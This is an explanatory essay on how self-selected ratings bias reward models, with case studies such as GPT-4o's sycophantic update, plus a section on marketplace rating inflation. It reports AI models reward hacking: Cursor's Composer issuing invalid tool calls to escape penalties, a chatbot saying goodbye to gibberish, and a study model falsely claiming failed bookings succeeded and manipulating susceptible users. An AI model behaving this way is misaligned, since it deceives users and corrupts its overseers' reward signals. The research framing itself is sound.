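The same paper shows that such a trend is hard to interpret. Signs that a user was in a vulnerable state, such as acute distress or several crises at once, became more frequent in the rated interactions. Sharma and colleagues could not determine whether users had become more vulnerable, had become more willing to talk about it, or were a different set of raters. They suggest that the mix of raters could change as models make fewer basic errors, because fewer people would complain about errors and everyone else's ratings would make up a larger share of the total.

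The pool of raters also changes as new users arrive. According to Chatterji and colleagues, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. The earliest users were disproportionately men, but that gap later narrowed dramatically, and the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. The people who rated ChatGPT's answers in its first months were therefore a poor sample of its later users. When Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed users who gave feedback in May 2023, 63% were men and more than three quarters were under 35. Both figures may be too high, because they recruited partly through forums for programmers and AI enthusiasts. Early chatbot users resemble the fans who review a book in its first weeks, but a developer may still train new models on the chatbot users' ratings years later.

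### Arena's voters

Arena's voters choose between two answers, so their votes can't drift upward as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can, but the voters do select themselves. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who built the site, described its first months in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average. About 77% of the conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues expected the site's visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models.

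These visitors seem to vote with care. When the team asked computer science graduate students at Berkeley to judge a sample of the same comparisons, the students agreed with the visitors in 72% to 83% of cases and with one another in 79% to 90%. But these students probably have similar tastes to Arena's visitors, so the agreement shows that the votes aren't random, but not whether a nurse or a shopkeeper would have made the same choices.

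*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best result inflates scores even if every vote is sound. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would on average be about 10 points above the true level. In practice, versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real.

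The study also found that a few companies received most of the data on what Arena's visitors want. By its estimate, Google and OpenAI each obtained roughly a fifth of the data, while 83 models with openly available weights shared about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with prompts similar to Arena's rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be general skill, but a developer who trains on these votes is also fitting the model to the habits of one group of volunteers. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and replied that any developer may test models before release.

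Arena has since become a company, and in January 2026 it reported more than five million monthly users. That many people can't all be researchers and enthusiasts, and their numbers make the scores much less noisy. But they are still people who came to a website for comparing AI models, and nobody has a list of those who looked at two answers and left without voting.

### The people developers hire

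Among paid annotators, selection happens at hiring. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established the standard training method. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), candidates labelled sensitive passages and ranked sets of answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. The researchers aimed for about 75% agreement but did not apply the cutoff rigidly.

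Hiring annotators who agree with the researchers changes the odds that an annotator holds a given preference, just as a difference in response rates does. Suppose that 60% of applicants prefer concise answers, 40% prefer thorough ones, and the researchers also prefer concise ones. If 75% of the first group and 25% of the second pass a test of agreement with the researchers, 82% of the annotators will favour concise answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, the concise answer's score lead grows from 0.4 to 1.5. The annotators will also agree with one another more often, which looks like higher quality.

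OpenAI had some evidence that the effect was small. A second group of contractors, who had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT's answers about as often as the first group did. The team also split its annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. These models predicted the choices of the annotators they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. Both checks compared only people supplied by Upwork and Scale AI, so they provide little evidence about people those companies would not have supplied.

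The demographic figures for these workers also come from a self-selected group, the 19 who answered a voluntary survey. About half of the 19 were Filipino or Bangladeshi, roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to recruit more widely for the PRISM dataset. They enlisted 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples that matched the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant first answered questions about their background and values, then talked with several models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. Because the dataset links every score to a person, researchers can measure how the ranking of models changes when different people do the rating. The ranking did change, but participants also chose their own topics, so differences in taste are mixed with differences in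 topic.

PRISM found its participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and all of them had to work in English. Matching the census on age, sex and ethnicity doesn't make such people typical in other respects. Cooper and Zafiroglu narrowed the Prolific pool further for their ChatGPT survey, admitting only members with at least ten earlier submissions and an approval rate of 95% or more. This is a sensible guard against careless work, but it also favours people who have learned what researchers accept.

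Annotation has split into very different jobs. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), the trade union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. The recruiting company Mercor said in October 2025 that it paid its contractors, many of them doctors, lawyers and other specialists, more than $85 an hour on average. A specialist can catch an error that most users would miss, but may also value precision and technical detail more than most users do. A developer that moves its budget from general annotators to specialists therefore changes both the accuracy of its ratings and the tastes they reflect.

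## What selective feedback teaches a reward model

Voluntary ratings depend on how much people like an answer and how likely they are to rate that kind of answer. A reward model trained on these ratings learns a mixture of the two, in proportions that depend on how the developer handles unrated answers. Some developers exclude them and train the model to distinguish thumbs-up from thumbs-down. Others include them and train it to distinguish answers that received a thumbs-up or heart from all the rest.

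### Training on rated answers only

As before, q is the share of satisfied users, and a and b are the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. All three can now depend on the kind of answer, x. The kind can be defined by anything the reward model can detect in the prompt and the answer, such as topic, length or tone. We again assume that everyone who rates does so honestly.

Suppose that users gave a thumbs-up to a share f of the rated answers of one kind. If the classifier outputs the probability p for that kind, its average loss there is

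−f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is (p − f) / [p(1 − p)], which is zero only at p = f. With enough data, the classifier therefore outputs the share of thumbs-up among the rated answers. By the odds identity, the odds of a thumbs-up among those answers are [q / (1 − q)] × [a / b]. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [p(x) / (1 − p(x))] = log [q(x) / (1 − q(x))] + log [a(x) / b(x)].

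The classifier learns the true log-odds of satisfaction plus a false reward. The false reward is largest for the kinds of answer that satisfied users are most likely to rate, relative to dissatisfied users.

As with products in a shop, the ranking doesn't change if the ratio a/b is the same for every kind of answer. If the ratio varies, the worse of two answers ranks higher whenever its advantage in log(a/b) is larger than its deficit in true log-odds.

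If ratings are missing at random within a topic, as Morandi and Viswanathan assume, then a equals b there and the false reward is zero. The ratio may also differ between prompts but not between answers to the same prompt, perhaps because users who ask about code complain more than users who ask about poetry. The false reward then raises or lowers the scores of all the candidate answers to a prompt together, so it doesn't change which of them training favours. It distorts training when the ratio varies with features that a language model can change from one answer to the next, such as length, warmth or a question at the end.

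### Training on thumbs-up against everything else

In the other design, the label is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for either a thumbs-down or silence. By the same argument, the classifier outputs the share of all answers of a kind that earn a thumbs-up:

p(x) = q(x) × a(x).

The formula doesn't depend on how often dissatisfied users respond, because complaints and silence get the same label. The model of Wang and colleagues, in which users copy a reply only if they like it and also act, leads to the same formula. They note that users may copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a chat reply, even one that satisfied them.

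Response rates have even more influence here. If an answer already satisfies 80% of users, satisfying the other 20% can raise its score by at most a quarter. A change of tone that makes satisfied users twice as likely to press the button doubles the score, even if the number of satisfied users stays the same.

### Clarifying questions and final answers

A user who asks for help planning a trip may first get a clarifying question about dates and budget, then an itinerary as the final answer one turn later. Suppose that both kinds of response satisfy 80% of users, and that dissatisfied users leave a rating 1% of the time for either kind. Satisfied users also rate final answers 1% of the time, but they rate clarifying questions only 0.2% of the time, because they reply and carry on. The table shows what the developer would learn from 100,000 responses of each kind.

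| | Final answers | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 800 | 160 |
| Thumbs-down | 200 | 200 |
| Score when training on rated answers only | 80% | 44% |
| Score when training on thumbs-up against everything else | 0.8% | 0.16% |

A reward model trained only on rated responses would prefer final answers to clarifying questions, although users like both equally. Clarifying questions would have to satisfy 95% of users to score as high as final answers. If the model were instead trained on thumbs-up against everything else, including unrated responses, clarifying questions could not score as high, because they would score only 0.2% even if they satisfied every user. A final answer that satisfied only 16% of users would score the same as a clarifying question that satisfied 80%.

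The bias can also run the other way. If dissatisfied users rated only 0.2% of clarifying questions and satisfied users rated 1%, the model trained on rated answers would score clarifying questions at 95%. Something close to this happened to Composer, a coding model that the company Cursor trains on the reactions of its live users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that part of the reward came from the model's edits to users' code. Clarifying questions contain no edits for users to reject, so Composer learned to ask them in place of making risky edits, and the team had to change the reward to stop the rate of editing from collapsing.

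Cursor's own data processing had produced a similar gap. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing structured requests called tool calls, and the team at first discarded cases in which a call was invalid. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded case could never bring a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

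### From a false reward to a changed model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far training moves a language model when the reward favours some behaviour. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result gives each answer y a new probability proportional to

(old probability of y) × e^(β × r(y)).

Here r is the reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If r is the log-odds score of a model trained on rated answers, the false reward multiplies an answer's weight by (a/b)^β.

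Suppose a language model responds to vague requests with a clarifying question 30% of the time. In the example above, a/b is 1 for final answers and 0.2 for clarifying questions. With β = 1, training reduces the share of clarifying questions to 8%, and with β = 2 to under 2%. Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates has a similar effect. If every final answer outscores every clarifying question, the top-scoring response of four is a question only when all four are questions, which happens 0.8% of the time.

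Shapira and colleagues also show that training shifts a model's behaviour most where that behaviour varied to begin with. A model that almost always asks, or almost never does, changes little under moderate pressure.

### Meta's thumbs-up model

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main part of the reward was a Bradley-Terry model fitted to annotators' comparisons. The team also trained classifiers to predict what users would do after a message, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes, send a heart, or press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Most of these classifiers learned from labels that were 1 if the user gave the signal and 0 otherwise, so the thumbs-up model estimated the probability that a user was satisfied multiplied by the rate at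 which satisfied users press thumbs-up.

The team found four biases in the thumbs-up model that made it unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. The model had at first looked sound in a small study, where its scores correlated highly with those of the annotators' model and rose from one version to the next.

Users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying message that came before it, so the model favoured long answers over clarifying questions. The worked example follows this pattern. The paper gives no response rates, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, and the model learned to reward flattery.

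The ratio of positive to negative labels differed widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can therefore predict labels from the type of conversation, regardless of the answer's quality. This wouldn't change the ranking of answers to the same prompt if they all belonged to the same type, but it could give a higher score to an answer that steers the conversation towards a type that gets more thumbs-up. The model also relied too heavily on signs of satisfaction in earlier turns. That bias comes less from users not leaving ratings than from uncertainty about what a thumbs-up refers to, since a user may be rating the whole conversation.

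The twelfth version, V12, showed what can happen when training optimizes a learned reward too hard. The team measured each new version's win rate, which is how often a reward model scored its answer higher than the old version's. V12's win rate was 70.7% on user traffic, where successful versions had stayed between 50% and 65%, but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a seven-day test with real users, engagement depth, the amount of use among people who used the product, fell by 2.9%, whereas the previous version had raised it by 18.2%. Engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the product, rose by only 0.05%.

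Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. They think training had moved the language model towards answers that the reward model could not score reliably. Because the annotators' preferences were the main part of the reward, V12 is evidence about excessive optimisation in general, not about self-selection in particular. The reward model also does not explain every unwanted habit. In a separate experiment, the team removed all emojis from the reward model's input, but the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the language model was imitating earlier turns of the conversation.

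After V12, the team aimed to keep win rates below 65% and kept the user signals out of direct reinforcement learning. The only user-signal models it used were the thumbs-up and continuation models, which provided extra scores for ranking candidate answers. The best answers then became training examples. This limits the damage, because picking the best of k candidates can make a behaviour at most k times as common. The limit applies to a single round of selection, so a bias can still build up over many releases.

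### Meta's love reactions

Han and colleagues used a user signal, hearts, as a direct target, and their live test shows what the language model learned from it. Their classifier predicted hearts from the answer and up to ten earlier turns of conversation. They combined it with the annotators' helpfulness model and a safety model trained on comparisons of answers to hostile prompts. Each of the three had its own set of prompts in training.

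The love model predicted hearts well. Its average scores for ten earlier language models, all tested on the same 10,000 prompts, had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each model had produced in live tests. But this measures how well the love model predicts q × a, which a model can do almost perfectly without distinguishing answers that pleased people from answers that merely prompted them to react. The team found it poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users seldom send a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the team relied on the safety reward to offset it.

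The live test randomly assigned users to one of three language models, with at least a million prompts for each. A weight of 0.1 on the love score raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%, from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,100 and 1,280. The published confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. It treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many, so the true uncertainty is larger. The smaller gain may therefore be due to chance, though the larger one is much less likely to be.

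The average helpfulness score fell as hearts rose, from 1.53 for the baseline to 1.46 at the moderate weight and 1.28 at the aggressive one. The paper describes the total drop as 16%, but percentages mean little on a Bradley-Terry scale, which has no natural zero. A gap of 0.25 points means the reward model predicts that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer in about 56% of comparisons.

Both models trained to earn heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and they said goodbye more often. The share of messages containing "bye" was 0.72% for the baseline and 2.0% and 2.8% for the two trained models. In the training data, such messages were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, since users often send a heart as they leave. The more heavily optimised model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. This is reward hacking,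 in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

The goodbyes explain little of the gain. If messages with "bye" earn twice the usual rate of hearts, two percentage points more of them would raise the overall rate by about 2%, but it rose by 28%. Most of the increase probably came from a more cheerful tone, which was the change the team found most visible. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The live test counted hearts, so it can't show whether cheerful answers pleased more people or made the same people readier to send a heart.

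Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair, and trained a classifier to predict whether annotators had chosen it. The classifier was only about 3% less accurate at ranking answers than a model trained on the full pairs. Every answer in that experiment had a label, so the result suggests that single ratings can work well when none are missing, and that the format of the data was not the main problem.

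### Training on replies

A developer can avoid the problem of missing ratings by using a signal that every message produces, such as whether the user wrote back. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested this on 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot. They trained classifiers on several signals from the user's next message, had the chatbot write 20 candidate replies, and picked the one with the highest score.

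| Signal | Lead over the original chatbot in human judgments | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User replied | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| User's reply had at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| User's reply was joyful and had at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

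Selecting for replies made the chatbot more controversial and less friendly, and people liked it no better. The researchers suggest that it may have been provoking users into replying once more. Users can reply without being satisfied, so this reward model learned to predict little more than whether they would respond. Adding the user's mood to the label made it reflect satisfaction again and halved the controversial messages.

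All the signals increased the share of messages that asked for information, but training on hearts reduced follow-up questions. Part of the increase came from the selection procedure, since ranking candidates by the chatbot's own probabilities also raised the share to 43%. Still, a question invites a reply and delays a goodbye, so how highly a reward model scores it depends heavily on which reaction the developer counts.

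### The April 2025 update of GPT-4o

The best-known case of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI said the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

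Along with the thumbs signal, the update added fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past chats. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs signal had probably added to the flattery. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account reports results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so the size of its effect remains an informed guess.

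The company's checks before release did not catch the flattery. The model did well on automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations that the company used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company also tried the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. It released the update based on that trial. Thumbs collected in a trial have the same selection bias as thumbs collected for training, so they could not have shown that the reward was wrong.

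### Selection or a sincere taste for flattery

Self-selection could make a model flatter its users even if flattery pleased nobody more than a plain answer did. People who enjoy a compliment may be quick to press thumbs-up, while those who find it cloying may shrug and move on. But there is a simpler explanation, which is that raters sincerely prefer flattery. The difference in score between a flattering answer F and a plain answer P, for a model trained on rated answers, contains both:

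[log-odds of q(F) − log-odds of q(P)] + [log(a(F)/b(F)) − log(a(P)/b(P))].

The first bracket is the difference due to sincere preference, and the second is the difference due to selection. Experiments in which every participant gives a rating remove the second bracket, so any remaining difference is a sincere preference among those participants.

Several experiments have found that people prefer sycophantic models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model more than one that didn't flatter them, and rated the quality of its answers 9% higher on average. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.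 Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

People's preference for agreeable answers has limits. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of the same model, which differed only in their instructions. Some participants discussed policy questions with the model and others had it comment on their emails. Participants found the version told to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the rest, although it kept to the truth under pressure in 82% of cases, against 60% for the version with no special instructions. But the two versions told to flatter scored no better than the one with no special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test. *Sycophancy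 Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) likewise finds that ratings of quality rose as answers went from critical to neutral or affirming, and fell once they became sycophantic.

Sincere preference can therefore explain why ratings push a model towards warmth and agreement, but it doesn't easily explain why a model would go as far as GPT-4o did. Selection might explain the difference. Training itself might too, since a reward model that has learned that warmer is better may keep rewarding warmth beyond the point where people stop liking it. Shapira and colleagues show that as optimisation gets stronger, the result depends more on the highest-scoring answers, so a few flattering answers with very high scores can outweigh a modest average. They also show that flattery can grow even when annotators rate everything. If those annotators lean towards agreement, the reward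 model can learn to score agreeing with a user's false belief above correcting it.

None of these experiments compared voluntary and compulsory ratings of the same answers, so the size of the second bracket is unknown. The right remedy depends on whether silent users also like flattery. If they dislike it, asking a random sample of users would reveal that. If they like it too, asking everyone would produce the same flattering model, and the developer would have to measure something else, such as accuracy or whether people are still satisfied weeks later. OpenAI mainly took the second approach when it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release and might add an opt-in trial phase, although volunteers for such a trial would also be self-selected.

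### Training that exploits the raters

The derivations assume that people know whether an answer served them well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when they don't. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up to especially good conversations and a thumbs-down to especially bad ones. The researchers trained the small model Llama 3 8B on these ratings, let it hold new conversations, and repeated the cycle. The settings were therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky decisions, and political questions.

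The model at first behaved well in almost all the settings. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage harmful plans when the simulated user wanted approval, and to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, since the user could not see the error. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting susceptible. The model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and misbehaved only with them. In the formula, the kind of answer x includes what the prompt reveals about the user, so an answer can earn a high reward with one group even if it would repel everyone else.

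These simulations are more about bad judgment by raters than about missing ratings. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable. They also put hints about who was gullible in the prompts, which made the targeting easier than it would be with real people. They concede that the feedback isn't representative of users, but argue that a small susceptible minority is enough for the result to matter. Selective rating could give such a minority more influence. If the susceptible 2% rated ten times as often as everyone else, they would supply 17% of the ratings.

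The team's remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Having another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data helped more, but in some settings it led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

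## Why marketplace ratings crowd the top of the scale

Selection can distort an average even when every rater is honest. On sites where people rate other people, such as freelancers, hosts and drivers, many raters also give higher scores than they think the service deserved. Rating inflation occurs when this generosity grows over time. It is easy to confuse with selection and real improvement, which also raise scores.

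Let q again be the share of satisfied customers, and a and b the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied ones. Let λ be the share of dissatisfied raters who give a good score anyway. The share of good scores is then

[q × a + (1 − q) × b × λ] / [q × a + (1 − q) × b].

Suppose a site satisfies 80% of its customers, who all respond at the same rate and rate honestly, so 80% of scores are good. That share could rise to 90% because the site starts satisfying 90% of its customers, because satisfied customers become 2.25 times as likely to respond as dissatisfied ones, or because half of the dissatisfied raters start giving good scores. The scores look the same in all three cases, but only in the first is the next customer more likely to be satisfied.

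### A labour market whose scores rose by a star

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a website where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. After each contract, the employer scores the worker from one to five on six criteria, and the site combines these into one score. The average rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2019) identifies the site as oDesk and reports a one-star rise over seven years, citing an earlier version of the study.

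Missing feedback could distort these scores less than it can in most rating systems, since 81.8% of the employers who could leave feedback did so. Filippas and colleagues also found that scores rose in much the same way for first-time and experienced employers, for new and repeat pairings, for contracts under $100 and over $1,000, and within each of the two most common kinds of task. A shift from one of these groups to another therefore can't explain the increase. But scores might have risen because the site improved for everyone at once, for example through better search tools.

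To separate improvement from inflation, the researchers needed a second measure of satisfaction that was under less pressure to rise. The method is to learn from early data which score usually accompanies each value of the second measure, and then use that relationship to predict later scores:

inflation = average actual score − average predicted score.

One such measure was private feedback, in which the site asked employers whether they would hire the freelancer again for a similar project and promised not to show the answer to workers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", whereas fewer than 4% of public scores in the same period were three stars or lower. Of the employers who answered "definitely not", 28.4% gave at least four stars in public. Almost no employers publicly criticised a worker they had praised in private.

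In June 2014 the site replaced this question with a private score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, private scores fell while public scores for the same contracts rose slightly. Relative to their starting values, the two averages moved 3.5 percentage points apart. Employers may still have been getting used to the new question during those nine months, although the share who answered it stayed steady.

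Written reviews covered the whole period. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict an employer's score from the words of the review, using 1,492 reviews from the earliest quarter. Actual scores rose from 3.96 to 4.86, while the scores predicted from the text rose only to 4.25. The difference of 0.61 stars is about two-thirds of the rise. Using a second model, trained on 10,555 reviews from later quarters, the researchers attributed 56.6% of the rise to inflation.

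Filippas and colleagues consider these estimates lower bounds, because written praise can inflate too. One employer called a freelancer's work "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". But the method can also overstate inflation. Text is an imperfect guide to satisfaction, so a model that predicts scores from it tends to understate a real improvement. If a real rise of one star raised the prediction by only half a star, the predicted rise of 0.29 would reflect a real rise of 0.58, and inflation would explain about 36% of the total increase.

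Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. That increase is about as large as the rise in the site's overall average, and imperfect prediction is unlikely to account for all of it. In the later version, published in *Marketing Science*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) attribute "much of the observed increase" to inflation and give no percentage in the abstract, which is a fair reading of this evidence.

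Scores also became a poorer guide to which workers were good. Differences between workers explained 68% of the variation in scores within a quarter in 2007, but only 30% by 2016. This calculation assumes that workers' abilities varied as much at the end of the period as at the start. If the site had driven out its weakest workers, the remaining ones would have been more alike, and part of the drop would reflect that similarity rather than less informative scores.

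### The cost of giving a bad score

Filippas and colleagues trace the generosity to the harm that a bad score does to the worker. In their model, an employer who receives poor work can report it honestly or give good feedback anyway. Honesty brings a benefit b, such as the satisfaction of telling the truth. (This b is unrelated to the response rate.) Bad feedback costs the worker an amount Δw in future pay, and the employer feels a fraction c of that loss, whether as guilt or through the worker's complaints. The employer gives false praise when

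c × Δw ≥ b.

The loss Δw depends on how honest other employers are, because good feedback impresses nobody if everyone gives it. Let θ be the share of strong workers, who produce good work with probability q_H, while weak workers do so with probability q_L. Let k be the overall chance of poor work and p the share of employers who report it honestly. Then

Δw = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − p × k²).

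Suppose that half of the workers are strong, and that strong workers succeed 80% of the time and weak ones 20%. If all employers are honest, bad feedback costs a worker 0.36 times the value of a successful job. Suppose also that the benefit of honesty is 0.1 and that employers' values of c are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Employers who feel more than 28% of the worker's loss will switch to false praise. As they switch, good feedback loses value and Δw shrinks, so the switching slows and then stops when 43% of employers are still honest. By then the share of good feedback has risen from 50% to 78%, with no change in the quality of the work. The site's scores followed a similar path, rising fastest in the first year and then levelling off.

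The researchers also describe a spiral that this basic model leaves out. When most workers have nearly perfect scores, a middling score hurts a worker more than it used to, so raters start to avoid middling scores too, and the cutoff for a good score rises. In the basic model, the penalty for bad feedback instead shrinks as false praise spreads. An extension comes closer to the spiral by adding disastrous work, which only weak workers produce and employers always report. Bad feedback then becomes a stronger and stronger sign of a weak worker, and those who receive it earn less and less.

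Evidence from other sites suggests that rare bad ratings hurt the people who receive them. Garg and Johari cite research on eBay in which a seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a decline of 8%. They also report that an average of 4.6 stars puts an Uber driver at risk of losing access to the app. They conclude that raters now give the top score for any acceptable experience and use the rest of the scale for degrees of failure. They found that rewording the scale could weaken this norm.

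The labour market provided a more direct test in March 2015, when it began showing each worker's average private score to future employers. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so workers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. Private scores still began to rise at once, while the tone of written reviews barely changed, which suggests that fear of retaliation from the worker wasn't employers' only reason to be less candid. In the researchers' preferred analysis, the gap between actual private scores and those predicted from the review text grew by 0.07 points immediately and by another 0.01 points each month.

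This result favours guilt over fear but doesn't settle the matter. Filippas and colleagues note that workers may have started telling employers how much the private score mattered. The effect was also small on a ten-point scale, and the site made the change for everyone, which left no comparison group of employers who still rated in secret.

### Airbnb, eBay and Uber

Filippas and colleagues found rising average ratings on four other marketplaces: a second labour market, a home-sharing site, a rental site and a service that assigns a nearby provider to each customer. The increases were much smaller than on the first site, and the researchers didn't estimate how much came from greater satisfaction and how much from inflation. Customers of the last service don't choose their provider, so the rise there can't be the result of customers selecting a favourite they have used before.

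Scores clustered near the top at a single point in time are weaker evidence of inflation, because they may have been high from the start. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers found in *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb* that 94% of Airbnb properties had an average of 4.5 or 5 stars in 2015, and 91% did in 2018. The mean was 4.7 stars, compared with 3.8 for hotels on TripAdvisor. Holiday rentals on TripAdvisor averaged 4.6 to 4.7 stars, however, so the gap may not reflect inflation specific to Airbnb. Guests may enjoy rentals more than hotels, or may judge a private owner more gently than a company on any site.

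The researchers matched properties listed on both Airbnb and TripAdvisor by location, name and description, and found 2,234 pairs in 2015. Among these, 14% more properties had at least 4.5 stars on Airbnb than on TripAdvisor, but the average ratings differed by only 0.1 stars. Most of the 0.9-star gap between Airbnb and hotels therefore comes from the kind of accommodation.

The remaining difference has several possible causes. Airbnb hosts and guests rate each other, while on TripAdvisor only travellers give ratings. But Airbnb already withheld each review until both sides had written theirs or 14 days had passed, and a field experiment suggests that introducing this rule had little effect on scores. The two sites may also attract different travellers, and TripAdvisor doesn't require proof that a reviewer stayed at the property. The two sites' ratings of a property were only weakly correlated,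 which might reflect different tastes or might result from the compression of scores, because both sites round averages to the nearest half star and few properties fall below 4.5.

*Review Text as a Leading Indicator of Displayed Reputation* (Safari, 2026) reports that a typical listing in 34 American markets still displays between 4.5 and 5 stars. The text of past reviews predicts how a listing's rating will move over the following year, so guests evidently notice differences that the displayed rating does not yet reflect. The movement is tiny, about a hundredth of a star for each standard deviation of warmth in the text.

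On eBay, half of all sellers have 100% positive feedback, and even a seller at the tenth percentile has 98.2%, according to research that Filippas and colleagues cite. They add that dissatisfied users often leave no feedback, so selection could explain much of these high scores. By the odds identity, a seller who satisfied 90% of buyers would have 98.2% positive feedback if satisfied buyers were six times as likely to leave feedback. Garg and Johari report that more eBay transactions end in a dispute than in negative feedback, so many unhappy buyers complain in private without leaving a bad rating.

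The best evidence that high ratings partly reflect real quality comes from Uber. Nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 received five stars. Susan Athey and colleagues compared ratings with driving data from about 6.9 million rides in the city. Riders tended to give higher ratings to safer trips, such as those at a steady, moderate speed, according to Stanford GSB's *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance*. Athey, Castillo and Chandar's *Service Quality on Online Platforms* also found that drivers improved after a warning about low ratings. Some high scores therefore reflect good driving, which the threat attached to low ratings helped to produce. That threat also gives sympathetic riders a reason not to rate a mediocre trip poorly.

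### What platforms gain from high scores

A marketplace that takes a commission on every sale has a reason to tolerate inflated ratings. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models a site with good sellers, who deliver what they sell, and bad sellers, who take the money and deliver nothing. The site labels a good seller "good" with probability α and a bad seller "good" with probability β. Buyers know both probabilities and buy if they expect to gain. Sellers gradually imitate whichever kind of seller earns more.

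A sale by a good seller is worth r to each side, where r is less than 1. A bad seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1. If the site charges a commission c, good sellers survive only if

α × (r − c) > β × (1 − c).

When this condition holds, the share of good sellers settles at

(1 − β) / [r × (1 − α) + (1 − β)].

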